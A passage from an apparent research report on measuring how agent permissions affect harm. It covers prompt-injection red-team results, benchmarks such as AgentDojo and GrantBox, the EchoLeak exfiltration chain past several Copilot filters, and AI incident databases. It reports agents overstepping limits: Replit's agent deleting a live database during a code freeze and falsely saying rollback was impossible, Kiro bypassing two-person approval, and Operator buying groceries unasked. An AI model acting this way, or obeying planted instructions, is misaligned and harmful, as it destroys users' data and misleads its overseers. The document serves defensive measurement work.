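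Designing the tasks would be harder. The same request has to make sense to an assistant with no permissions and to one with all five, and several configurations have to be able to cause the harm being scored. If the only harm scored is money leaving the account, the 16 configurations without payment access will all score zero, and the results will show little more than which configurations had that access. Every configuration could cause a broader harm, such as the firm losing money because of the assistant's advice or actions, so scoring that instead would also keep the multiplicative prediction defined.

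## Red-team tests of complete agents

Most published figures on agent security come from tests of a complete agent with all its tools switched on. A red team of testers plays the attacker and tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The result describes one combination of model, harness, permissions and safeguards, so a firm has to work out how much of it, if any, applies to a single permission.

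### What the success rate counts

Each test needs a task for the agent, a place where the attacker's text can reach the agent, and a forbidden action that a program or a judge can recognise. For example, the office assistant might have to summarise the day's mail when one message contains an instruction to forward a contract. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the contract, whether or not it also writes a good summary.

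Some benchmarks replay a fixed set of hostile texts, but Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Its tests also include a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for attacks the company has missed.

A red team's reported success rate depends as much on the denominator as on the attacks. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds exactly once in five of them. Its success rate is 0.5% per attempt but 50% per scenario. The email contest described earlier had a similar gap between its per-attempt and per-team rates.

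### Browser, coding and computer use

Anthropic breaks its results down by setting. VentureBeat reported the coding and computer-use figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In computer use, the model operates ordinary programs through the screen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives the browser figures for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The table also includes OpenAI's 2025 results for Operator.

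| Setting | Model | Attempts or cases | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | None | 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt | None | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 attempts | None | 78.6% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 148 cases | None | 80.4% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 148 cases | On | 7.4% |
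| Browser | Mythos Preview | 148 cases | None | 0.7% |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | 148 cases | On | 0% |
| Browser | Operator | 31 scenarios | None | 62% |
| Browser | Operator | 31 scenarios | Final version | 23% |

The Opus 4.6 rows use different measures, so they don't show that a browser is far more dangerous than a coding environment. The browser figures are shares of test cases (119 of 148 without safeguards), while the 17.8% for computer use is the success rate of a single attempt. The browser rows also show that the permission alone has little effect on the rate. With the same kind of access, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.6 to about a tenth, and replacing the model cut it to less than a hundredth.

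Newer models have continued to get better at resisting attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be about 2.3%. On a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

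Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the newer model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of misuse by the user, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can therefore become better at resisting instructions that outsiders plant in material such as emails without becoming better at refusing a malicious user.

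Comparisons between successive releases also need care. Digital Applied (2026) relays coding rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 0%. Either Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.6 or Anthropic had made the test harder, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

### Public contests

Contests bring in far more attackers than a company can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes the largest contest held up to that time, in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Only about 3.3% of the attacks (more than 60,000) made an agent break its rules, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

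*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a successor that covered coding, computer use and connected tools. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried it out and did not mention it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

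The two averages are nearly equal, probably by coincidence. Contestants choose which agents to attack and how long to persist, and they copy methods that work, so an average over all their attacks depends on those choices as well as on the agents.

### One per cent, a hundred times

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

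$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a 1% success rate for an agent that a persistent attacker would probably compromise.

The results for Opus 4.6 in computer use show how far real attack attempts are from being independent. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but in the test it was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Most likely, some scenarios were easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so most of the later attempts went into scenarios where nothing worked.

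When $p$ varies between scenarios, the formula becomes

$$P_k = 1 - \mathrm{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

where E stands for the average over scenarios. As an invented example, suppose the average is again 1%, but one scenario in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable scenario and nowhere else, so the overall figure is 10% instead of 63%. For any given average, variation between scenarios lowers the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts.

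Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first. How much an attacker can learn depends on the deployment. Contestants usually find out at once whether they have succeeded, but someone who emails the office assistant may hear nothing, and the manager may notice the odd message and block the sender.

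For these reasons, extrapolating from a short test is unreliable. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would grow to about 13% after 100 if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but it would stay at 2.0% if the attackers had already found every scenario that could fail.

The number of attempts is part of exposure, the first factor in the formula for expected harm. In the earlier example, the office assistant received an average of 0.5 hostile emails a month, so 100 attempts would take nearly 17 years. An attacker targeting the firm could send 100 in an afternoon. The firm cannot infer from a red team's success rate how frequent attempts will be.

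### The same tools at 3% and at 24%

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, shows how much the rate can change while the permissions stay the same. It simulates an assistant in four settings: a workspace with email and files, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions of them with an attack planted in something the agent reads.

In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with all its tools and no added defence. Changing only the style of the planted text raised the attack success rate from 3.2% for a plain command to 24.3% for a message presented as important instructions. An assessor who tested only plain commands would have reported about an eighth of the higher rate.

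With the stronger attack, the rate was 6.6% in the travel setting, 13.4% in the workspace, 36.5% in the bank and 56.4% in Slack. The attacker's goals differ between settings, so these figures do not establish that messaging is the most dangerous capability. One of the Slack attacks only has to make the agent visit a web page, which a model may do far more readily than send money to a stranger.

The system cards have the same problem, because the browser and coding tests also differ in the user's tasks, the attackers' effort and goals, and the defences in place.

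### Withholding tools from the same agent

A tester can better estimate the effect of permissions by running the same tasks and attacks with fewer tools. AgentDojo includes a simple filter for this. Before the model reads any outside content, it picks the tools it expects to need. AgenTRIM filters tools again at each step. Betser and colleagues compared both with the unprotected agent, using the stronger attack and averaging over five runs.

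| Arrangement | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo's filter | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

The simple filter reduced successful attacks by about four-fifths, but it also lowered ordinary task completion by 8 percentage points. This is the closest result here to an ablation, and it is good evidence that tools the agent doesn't need add risk. It doesn't show how much risk any particular tool adds, because the filter removes a different set for each task. This kind of filter also can't help when the attack needs the same tool as the task, such as a payment tool during a payment.

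AgenTRIM scores better in all three columns, but it changes more than the list of tools. It labels read-only tools low-risk and tools that change something high-risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it has access to all the low-risk tools and no others. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it has access to just the tools those calls need. When it proposes both, it has access to the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

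Two further components, a judge and a status manager, use language models. The judge approves or rejects each high-risk call, and the status manager breaks the work into short steps and summarises progress after each one. The judge is essential because the filtering rule will show the payment tool to an agent that has already been fooled into proposing a single payment. Attack success rose in tests that removed one or more of these components, and removing the status manager also clearly reduced task completion. The fall from 24.3% to 2.3% is therefore the effect of all the components together, and the rise in completed tasks is probably due more to the status manager than to hiding tools from the agent.

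One attack, which asks the agent to visit a web page, accounted for most of those that still worked. It appears in all 21 Slack tasks and succeeded about half the time, producing roughly 10 of the 14 or so successes in a full run. AgenTRIM counts fetching a page as low-risk because it changes nothing. The simpler filter let through only 4.0% of attacks in Slack, compared with AgenTRIM's 12.7%, perhaps because it could withhold the web tool when a task did not need it. A tool that only reads can still send data out, as the case of Claude spelling out private details by following links showed.

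Betser and colleagues saw similar reductions with two other models, from 35.9% to 2.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 49.2% to 4.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. All three models date from 2024. Withholding tools from a current model that already resists nearly all such attacks would prevent far fewer successful ones, at least in a test of this kind. AgenTRIM also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

The design assumes that giving an agent more tools never lowers its risk, but one of the paper's own experiments is a counterexample. Betser and colleagues wrote three policies, each of which requires the agent to call a safety tool whenever it uses a certain working tool. The ordinary agent broke the policies every time without the safety tools and never with them. This is partly true by definition, since an agent can't call a tool it lacks, but a real firm could be in the same position. For example,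 an assistant that can look up a supplier's registered bank details may make fewer bad payments than one that can only pay. A score that adds a positive weight for every tool would count the lookup as extra risk.

### Agents with real privileges

AgentDojo's bank and mailbox are simulations. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, a test environment built from ten real tool servers. The servers provide 122 tools for jobs such as managing cloud machines, databases, files and email. They run in an isolated container that the testers can rebuild after an attack does damage.

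A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It then rewrote each malicious request to include a plausible reason. The researchers planted five of the malicious requests, one at a time, in each ordinary request, which gave 500 attacks for every combination of model and working method.

The average attack success rate across GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, all without added defences, was 84.80%. The average was 90.55% when the agents decided on each step as they went and 79.05% when they wrote a plan first. Planning first lowered the rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2% but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-V3, from 85.8% to 87.8%. Changing the harness while keeping the same privileges therefore shifted the success rate by up to 20 points for some models and hardly at all for another.

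GrantBox has no condition with simulated tools or with fewer tools, so its 84.80% figure cannot show that real access makes an attack more likely to work. Real access does make the consequences of a successful attack more realistic. Failure rates also vary between tests. GPT-5 failed in 71% or 90% of the GrantBox cases, but in only 23% of the replayed attacks in the email contest.

The type of harm also affected attack success less than one might expect. When GPT-5 worked step by step, attacks aimed at destroying data succeeded 88% of the time and attacks aimed at stealing it 91%. Zhang and colleagues report that models were more likely to ask for confirmation when they noticed that an action was irreversible, especially when working with a plan, but they often failed to notice.

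*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents with working tools, but here the attacker controls some of the tools. It covers 12 kinds of attack, such as a tool with a misleading description or one that returns a false error message. Across 2,000 cases and 405 tools, the highest attack success rate was 75.83%. Stronger models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions and calling tools. The GrantBox results led to a similar conclusion.

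That finding seems to conflict with the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, but both can be true if skill at using tools helps attacks succeed and training against prompt injection makes them fail.

### The right tool on the wrong record

Tests that count only the use of forbidden tools can miss a large share of violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, checked whole runs for violations, including runs that ended with a correct answer. They wrote 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and office work. Each task specifies which tools and records an agent may use, and includes plausible records that are off limits. The user's request is always benign.

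The main experiment used teams of agents in ten combinations of model and harness. The scores below measure how well the agents followed the rules, weighted by the severity of violations. A score of 1 means no violations.

| Model and harness | Tools | Records and other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 |
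| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Scores were lower for resources than for tools in all ten combinations. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents usually pick a reasonable tool and then apply it to something irrelevant or unauthorised. For the office assistant, this could mean correctly choosing the "read a file" tool but opening the salary file when the job needs a supplier's contract.

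The gap was much smaller when one agent worked alone, with scores of 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for resources. Teams did worse on both, and their agents also leaked information to one another. A firm with a single assistant can expect fewer violations than the table suggests, though still more trouble with resources than with tools.

This is a problem for experiments that measure risk by switching tools on and off. Removing file access would stop the assistant from opening the salary file, but it would also stop the useful work. Allowing access only to the contracts folder would prevent the violation without removing the tool. An experiment that treats file access as one switch can't measure the benefit of this narrower permission, so at least some switches should control the scope of a tool's access.

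Across the ten combinations, higher task completion went with lower compliance, and violations increased with the number of actions an agent took. With GPT-5.4, Codex completed more of the work than OpenClaw did and broke more rules. Part of that difference arises because an agent that takes more actions has more chances to break a rule.

### An attack on a shipped product

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier, shows that attacks of this type also work outside test environments. Copilot could read a user's mail and documents to answer questions. An outsider's email could sit in the mailbox until the user asked about something related, and Copilot would then read it along with private files.

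The attack that Reddy and Gujral describe defeated several protections in a row, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which outside addresses the program could contact. Multiplying their separate failure rates to estimate the risk would have meant assuming that the failures were independent, but the attacker had designed one message to get past them all.

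The attack did not need permission to send email, because the data could leave when the user's program automatically loaded an image. That channel would not appear on a list of the assistant's tools. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The demonstration does not show how often an attacker would have succeeded.

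## What incident databases can and cannot show

Public databases of AI failures record what agents have done in real use, whereas red-team tests show what an attacker could make them do. A firm would struggle to use these databases to check whether agents with payment access do more damage than agents without it, because entries rarely describe permissions in any detail and no database counts the agents that caused no trouble.

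### How cases enter the general databases

Editors at the AI Incident Database, which includes the Summer Yue inbox case, build entries from published reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to accept a case if an AI system helped to cause a specific harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm is one that something outside the system prevented. If the office assistant tries to pay a fraudster and a bank clerk stops the transfer, the case may qualify, but if the assistant's own payment filter stops it, the case usually doesn't. The database therefore has few records of a system's own safeguards working, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often those safeguards fail.

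Each entry lists the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, and describes the event in about 500 characters. For agents, editors following the guide also describe the authority the agent exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages. The entry need not mention authority the agent held but didn't use, which may be far greater. For example, if an assistant that can delete files, send email and make payments deletes a folder, the entry need mention only the deletion.

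*Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database is a typical payment case. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery without his consent. The description mentions that Operator bypassed a confirmation step, but the database has no structured fields for the agent's tools, spending limit or approval settings. Operator's need for the journalist's grocery delivery logins is explained only in the newspaper article attached to the entry.

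AIAAIC, an independent repository that began in 2019, has a wider scope. It covers controversies as well as incidents, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case through *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in systems whose lack of transparency contributed to a backlash.

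The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles into events and OpenAI models sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated events. Another model then uses three articles per event to fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may appear as a separate event.

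Some entries in the monitor cover a report or a general trend rather than a single event, but each would count the same as an entry about one person losing a mailbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) covers a report from the software company SailPoint, in which 80% of companies using agents had seen them behave unexpectedly. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) covers a general trend.

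The databases also differ in which incidents they record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 AIAAIC entries with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both sets.

### 487 records and four routes to disclosure

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to record what the general databases leave out. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and merged duplicates among 602 candidates. The final registry contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, each with a supporting quotation. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement between reviewers. The researchers disclose that their employer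 sells agent-security products, which is a conflict of interest.

The registry records a case's outcome separately from how the case became public. An attack "in the wild" is one that somebody attempted outside a research setting, while a safety failure involves no attacker. A responsible disclosure is a report of a flaw in a real product, and a research demonstration shows that a harm is possible.

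| Route to disclosure | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) |

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The registry classes this as a safety failure with realised harm, and EchoLeak as a demonstrated harm.

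The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share mostly reflects who publishes, so it does not measure the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and vulnerability reports, the share would have been about 14% with the same amount of harm. One independent research site supplies 75 of the 336 records and none of the realised harms. Without that site, the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

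Records also differ greatly in scale. A malware campaign gets one record however many victims it has, and so does one person's deleted database.

The registry's most important gap for estimating the risk of each grant is that tool access is unknown for all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also judged the information on authority, reversibility and financial loss too thin to analyse. In 390 records, the sources do not establish how the system's safeguards performed. The registry does record where each failure occurred, such as in a browser agent or a memory store, but this doesn't show which capabilities the system had, since some browser agents can make payments and others can't. Adding fields to other databases would not be enough, because the registry already has fields for much of this information and the public reports lack the facts to fill them.

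### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

The registry sorts agents into four levels of autonomy based on how they acted in the incident. The first is an assistant answering a user's question, like the one EchoLeak exploited. The second is an approval-gated agent, which asks for confirmation before a consequential step. The third is a semi-autonomous agent, like Replit's, which ran several commands without approval while working on a task from its user. The fourth is a fully autonomous agent, which acts without anyone checking at the time, such as a bot that selects and publishes posts in a continuous loop.

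The share of records with realised harm rises steeply across these levels. The table compares that share with the proportion of records that became public as attacks in the wild or safety failures.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-agent records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Realised harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| In the wild or safety failure | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

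The two percentages are nearly the same at every level except semi-autonomous. Records about assistants come mostly from people who look for flaws and report them, while records about fully autonomous agents come more often from problems in use. Whatever the agent's autonomy, reports from people looking for flaws almost never involve realised harm, and records of problems in use usually do.

Direct standardisation is a way to adjust for this. It estimates what share of records at each level would involve realised harm if every level had the same mix of disclosure routes. For level $a$,

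$$\text{standardised share}_a = \sum_c w_c \, r_{c,a}$$

where $w_c$ is the proportion of all records that came by route $c$, and $r_{c,a}$ is the share with realised harm among records at level $a$ that came by that route. For the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues report standardised shares of 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the steep rise disappears.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%, because they cover different sets of records. The full catalogue adds 151 records to the 336, including 44 about physical machines with no generative model, 43 of which involved realised harm. It also includes cases in which a person acted on a model's output. Overall, 38% of records in the full catalogue involved realised harm, compared with 24% of the 336.

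The published counts are detailed enough to repeat the calculation for the 336 records alone. For assistants, the four routes have 56, 38, 164 and 78 records across all levels, and the assistants' own shares of realised harm are 2 of 3, 4 of 4, 1 of 57 and 0 of 19. This gives

$$\frac{56 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 38 \times \tfrac{4}{4} + 164 \times \tfrac{1}{57} + 78 \times \tfrac{0}{19}}{336} \approx 23\%$$

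The shares for the other levels are 28%, 22% and 32%. Most of the gap between assistants and fully autonomous agents has disappeared, although the autonomous agents still have the highest share.

Even that remaining lead depends on very few records. Two fully autonomous cases, a responsible disclosure and a research demonstration, contribute about 6 of the 32 points. The approval-gated level has only one attack in the wild and one safety failure, both with realised harm. If that attack had done no harm, the level's standardised share would be 11% instead of 28%.

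The adjustment also does not prove that autonomy is harmless. Safety failures often become public because they did damage. If autonomous agents do more damage, more of their records will come from failures that became public this way, and standardising will remove part of the effect that the firm wants to measure. To estimate that effect, a researcher would need to know how many agents were running at each level of autonomy and compare similar systems.

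### Failures that attack tests leave out

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for prompt injection with 1,054 cases. Each case pairs one of 17 tools that a user might call with one of 62 attacks. They found that the cases covered three of the registry's 12 kinds of deployment: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Matching cases to deployments involves some judgement, because InjecAgent runs every case in a generic harness.

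Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, but the registry includes 92 safety failures without one. Of these, 38 involve a generative agent that acted by itself, and most of the others are failures of physical machines. Of the 38, 34 caused real harm, making up 42% of the 81 realised harms among generative agents. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. A firm that tested its assistant only with hostile emails would miss these failures. To find them, it would have to vary the assistant's workload, permissions and means of recovery during ordinary tasks.

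The firm cannot use the 42% figure to decide how much of its testing budget to spend on such failures, because an attack that quietly copies a customer list is much less likely to appear in a public database than the deletion of a production system.

### What 695 incidents say about authority

Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from the two general databases, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, and selected 695 incidents in which an agent failed someone who was using or encountering it. Their broad definition of an agent includes Alexa speakers, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. When they checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 qualified, which suggests they missed roughly 230 incidents in all.

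They sorted the failures into 12 overlapping categories and recorded whether the person took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent worked alone between check-ins (high autonomy). Four categories relate most closely to permissions and control.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
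| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Authority given for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

The category for going beyond the request is the largest of the 12, and it makes up the same share at both levels. But it includes both Operator's egg purchase and a case where an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. Removing payment access would have prevented the first but not the second, so the 261 incidents in this category are not a count of harms caused by excessive permissions.

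The incidents in which authority spread are closer to the firm's problem. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned a bug. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, decided to delete and recreate the environment, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In an incident from another category, a company had issued an access token for managing web domains, but the token also allowed destructive changes. A Cursor coding agent used it to delete a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In both cases, a list of the permissions the company meant to grant would have understated the agent's real authority.

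Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the form a failure takes depends on how the deployer configures the agent as well as on the model. Several of the experiments described earlier support this plausible conclusion, but the 695 incidents cannot be used to test it because they include no controlled comparison of the same model on the same task with different permissions. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when products and press coverage had both changed. The researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

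The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC do not record details such as the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### The missing denominator

Incident counts are of little use for comparing the danger of two capabilities without the number of agents that have each one. For example, a hypothetical database lists 60 harmful payments and 20 harmful emails by agents in one year. We would need to know how many agents can make payments and how many can send email before concluding that payment access is three times as dangerous.

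| | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 60 | 20 |
| Rate if 100,000 agents can pay and 1,000,000 can send email | 6 per 10,000 agents | 0.2 per 10,000 agents |
| Rate if 600,000 agents can pay and 50,000 can send email | 1 per 10,000 agents | 4 per 10,000 agents |

The incident rate for payment is 30 times the rate for email in the first case and a quarter of it in the second, although the database entries are identical. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator".

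The number of agents is only one of the missing quantities. For a grant $g$, the expected number of public incidents is

$$N_g = A_g \, u_g \, h_g \, d_g$$

where $A_g$ is the number of agents that hold the grant, $u_g$ the average number of times each one uses it, $h_g$ the chance that a use causes harm, and $d_g$ the chance that a harm becomes public and reaches the database. The firm wants to know $h_g$, but the database supplies only $N_g$.

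If 100,000 agents each make 200 payments a year and half of all harmful payments become public, 60 public incidents in a year imply a harm rate of 6 per million payments. If only 1% of harmful payments become public, the same 60 incidents imply 300 per million. The chance of disclosure probably also varies between grants, because a wrong payment appears on a bank statement while a leaked email may go unnoticed for years.

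A rising count is just as hard to interpret. The number of recorded payment incidents could double because agents have become more error-prone, twice as many agents can pay, each agent pays more often, or journalists have become more interested in such incidents.

### What a database would need

A researcher could estimate risk per grant only if the database recorded every permission the agent held at the time of the incident, including those it did not use. Without the unused ones, the researcher could not tell whether agents with a certain combination of permissions fail more often. The table lists the main fields, with an invented incident as an example.

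| Field | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Grants held, with their scope | Inbox: read all mail, send to anyone. Payment: 200 euros each, no cumulative limit. Memory: kept for three months |
| Grants used in the incident | Inbox reading, payment |
| Model and harness | Names and versions |
| Trigger | Planted instruction in a supplier's email |
| Safeguards | Payment filter present but failed; no human approval |
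| Outcome | 50 payments completed, 3 more blocked |
| Loss and recovery | 10,000 euros lost, 4,000 recovered; the firm bore the rest |
| Route to disclosure | Reported by the firm after a bank query |

Vendors and deployers would have to supply the exposure data, because an incident report cannot contain them. For each month, a database would need the number of agents with each combination of grants, the number of tasks they handled and how often they used each grant. The office assistant's five grants make 32 combinations, so each month would need 32 rows, or more if the rows also distinguished scope. Counts of blocked attempts would show how often the safeguards worked. Somebody would also have to audit a random sample of deployments for harms that never became public, which is the only direct way to estimate $d_g$.

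Turri and Dzombak pointed out in 2022 that disclosure of AI incidents was not mandatory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that regulation is beginning to impose reporting duties. But a duty to report incidents improves only the incident count, $N_g$, unless it also covers agents that had no incidents.

Even complete data would not by itself isolate the effect of granting a capability, because firms that let agents make payments may differ in other ways too. Researchers would have to compare agents with the same model and harness, similar tasks, and otherwise similar permissions.

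Epidemiologists use case-control studies for rare harms, and the same method would work here without a count of every agent. A researcher would identify agents that had lost money, choose similar agents that had not, and compare their permissions. Suppose 60% of the agents that lost money had memory, compared with 30% of the others. The odds of having memory are then 1.5 in the first group and about 0.43 in the second, a ratio of 3.5. When the harm is rare, this odds ratio is close to the risk ratio for memory.

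If the researcher also recorded payment access, they could calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) from the ratios for memory alone, payment access alone and both together. The RERI would show whether having both increases the risk of harm by more than the sum of their separate effects, but not by how many percentage points. The result would be wrong if losses involving memory were more likely than others to become public, so the researcher would need to find cases in a way that does not depend on publicity, such as through insurers' or banks' records.

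## Reported incidents rebuilt with a control

An incident report usually names a cause, but nobody can rerun the original event without that cause to see whether the harm still happens. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, do the next best thing. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds reported incidents as offline simulations and runs current models on them with and without the reported cause, which they call the hazard. For a model $M$, they estimate

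$$\tau_M = R_M(\text{hazard present}) - R_M(\text{hazard absent})$$

where $R_M$ is the model's harm rate after the experimenter has put the hazard in or taken it out. If a model did harm in 6 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of 15 without it, $\tau_M$ would be 40 percentage points. It has the same form as the marginal contribution of a grant, with a hazard in place of the grant.

### The Replit deletion as an experiment

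In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. During a code freeze, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained that Replit did not cleanly separate preview, staging and production, and found that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

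In the rebuild, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application, under a system prompt that declares a code freeze. The tests share a database with the live site, and their setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. The control keeps the same task and tools, but its tests use a temporary database. A program inspects the database afterwards, because agents often misreport what they did.

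Across five models, about half of the runs with the shared database ended with the live records wiped, compared with none of the 15 control runs. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in its six runs or in 60 more that Wang and colleagues added later. In the runs they compared with commercial products, GPT-5.6-sol wiped the records in none of three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so many of the wipes must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each.

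Replit's own fix went further than the matched control because it removed a permission as well as a hazard. The company separated development from production databases, and its documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a table, reach production when the user publishes the application.

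### Five validity conditions

A rebuild has to meet five conditions. Three of them make $\tau_M$ a fair estimate of the hazard's effect within the simulation: some course of action must cause the harm when the hazard is present, no course of action may cause it in the control, and the two versions must differ only in the hazard. The researchers check these three by running a deliberately reckless script in both versions and comparing the files, tools and prompts.

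The remaining conditions concern how well the rebuild matches the original event. An ordinary attempt at the task has to reach the hazard, and every element has to come from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details. Each rebuild is checked against these conditions by a model from a different vendor than the builder's. A version of the Replit task with an added deadline that isn't in the report should fail this check.

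If nothing the model does in the control can cause the harm, the control's harm rate is zero by design, as it was for the text-only agents in the bank experiment. A measured rate near zero therefore confirms that the simulation works, and $\tau_M$ is almost the same as the harm rate with the hazard present.

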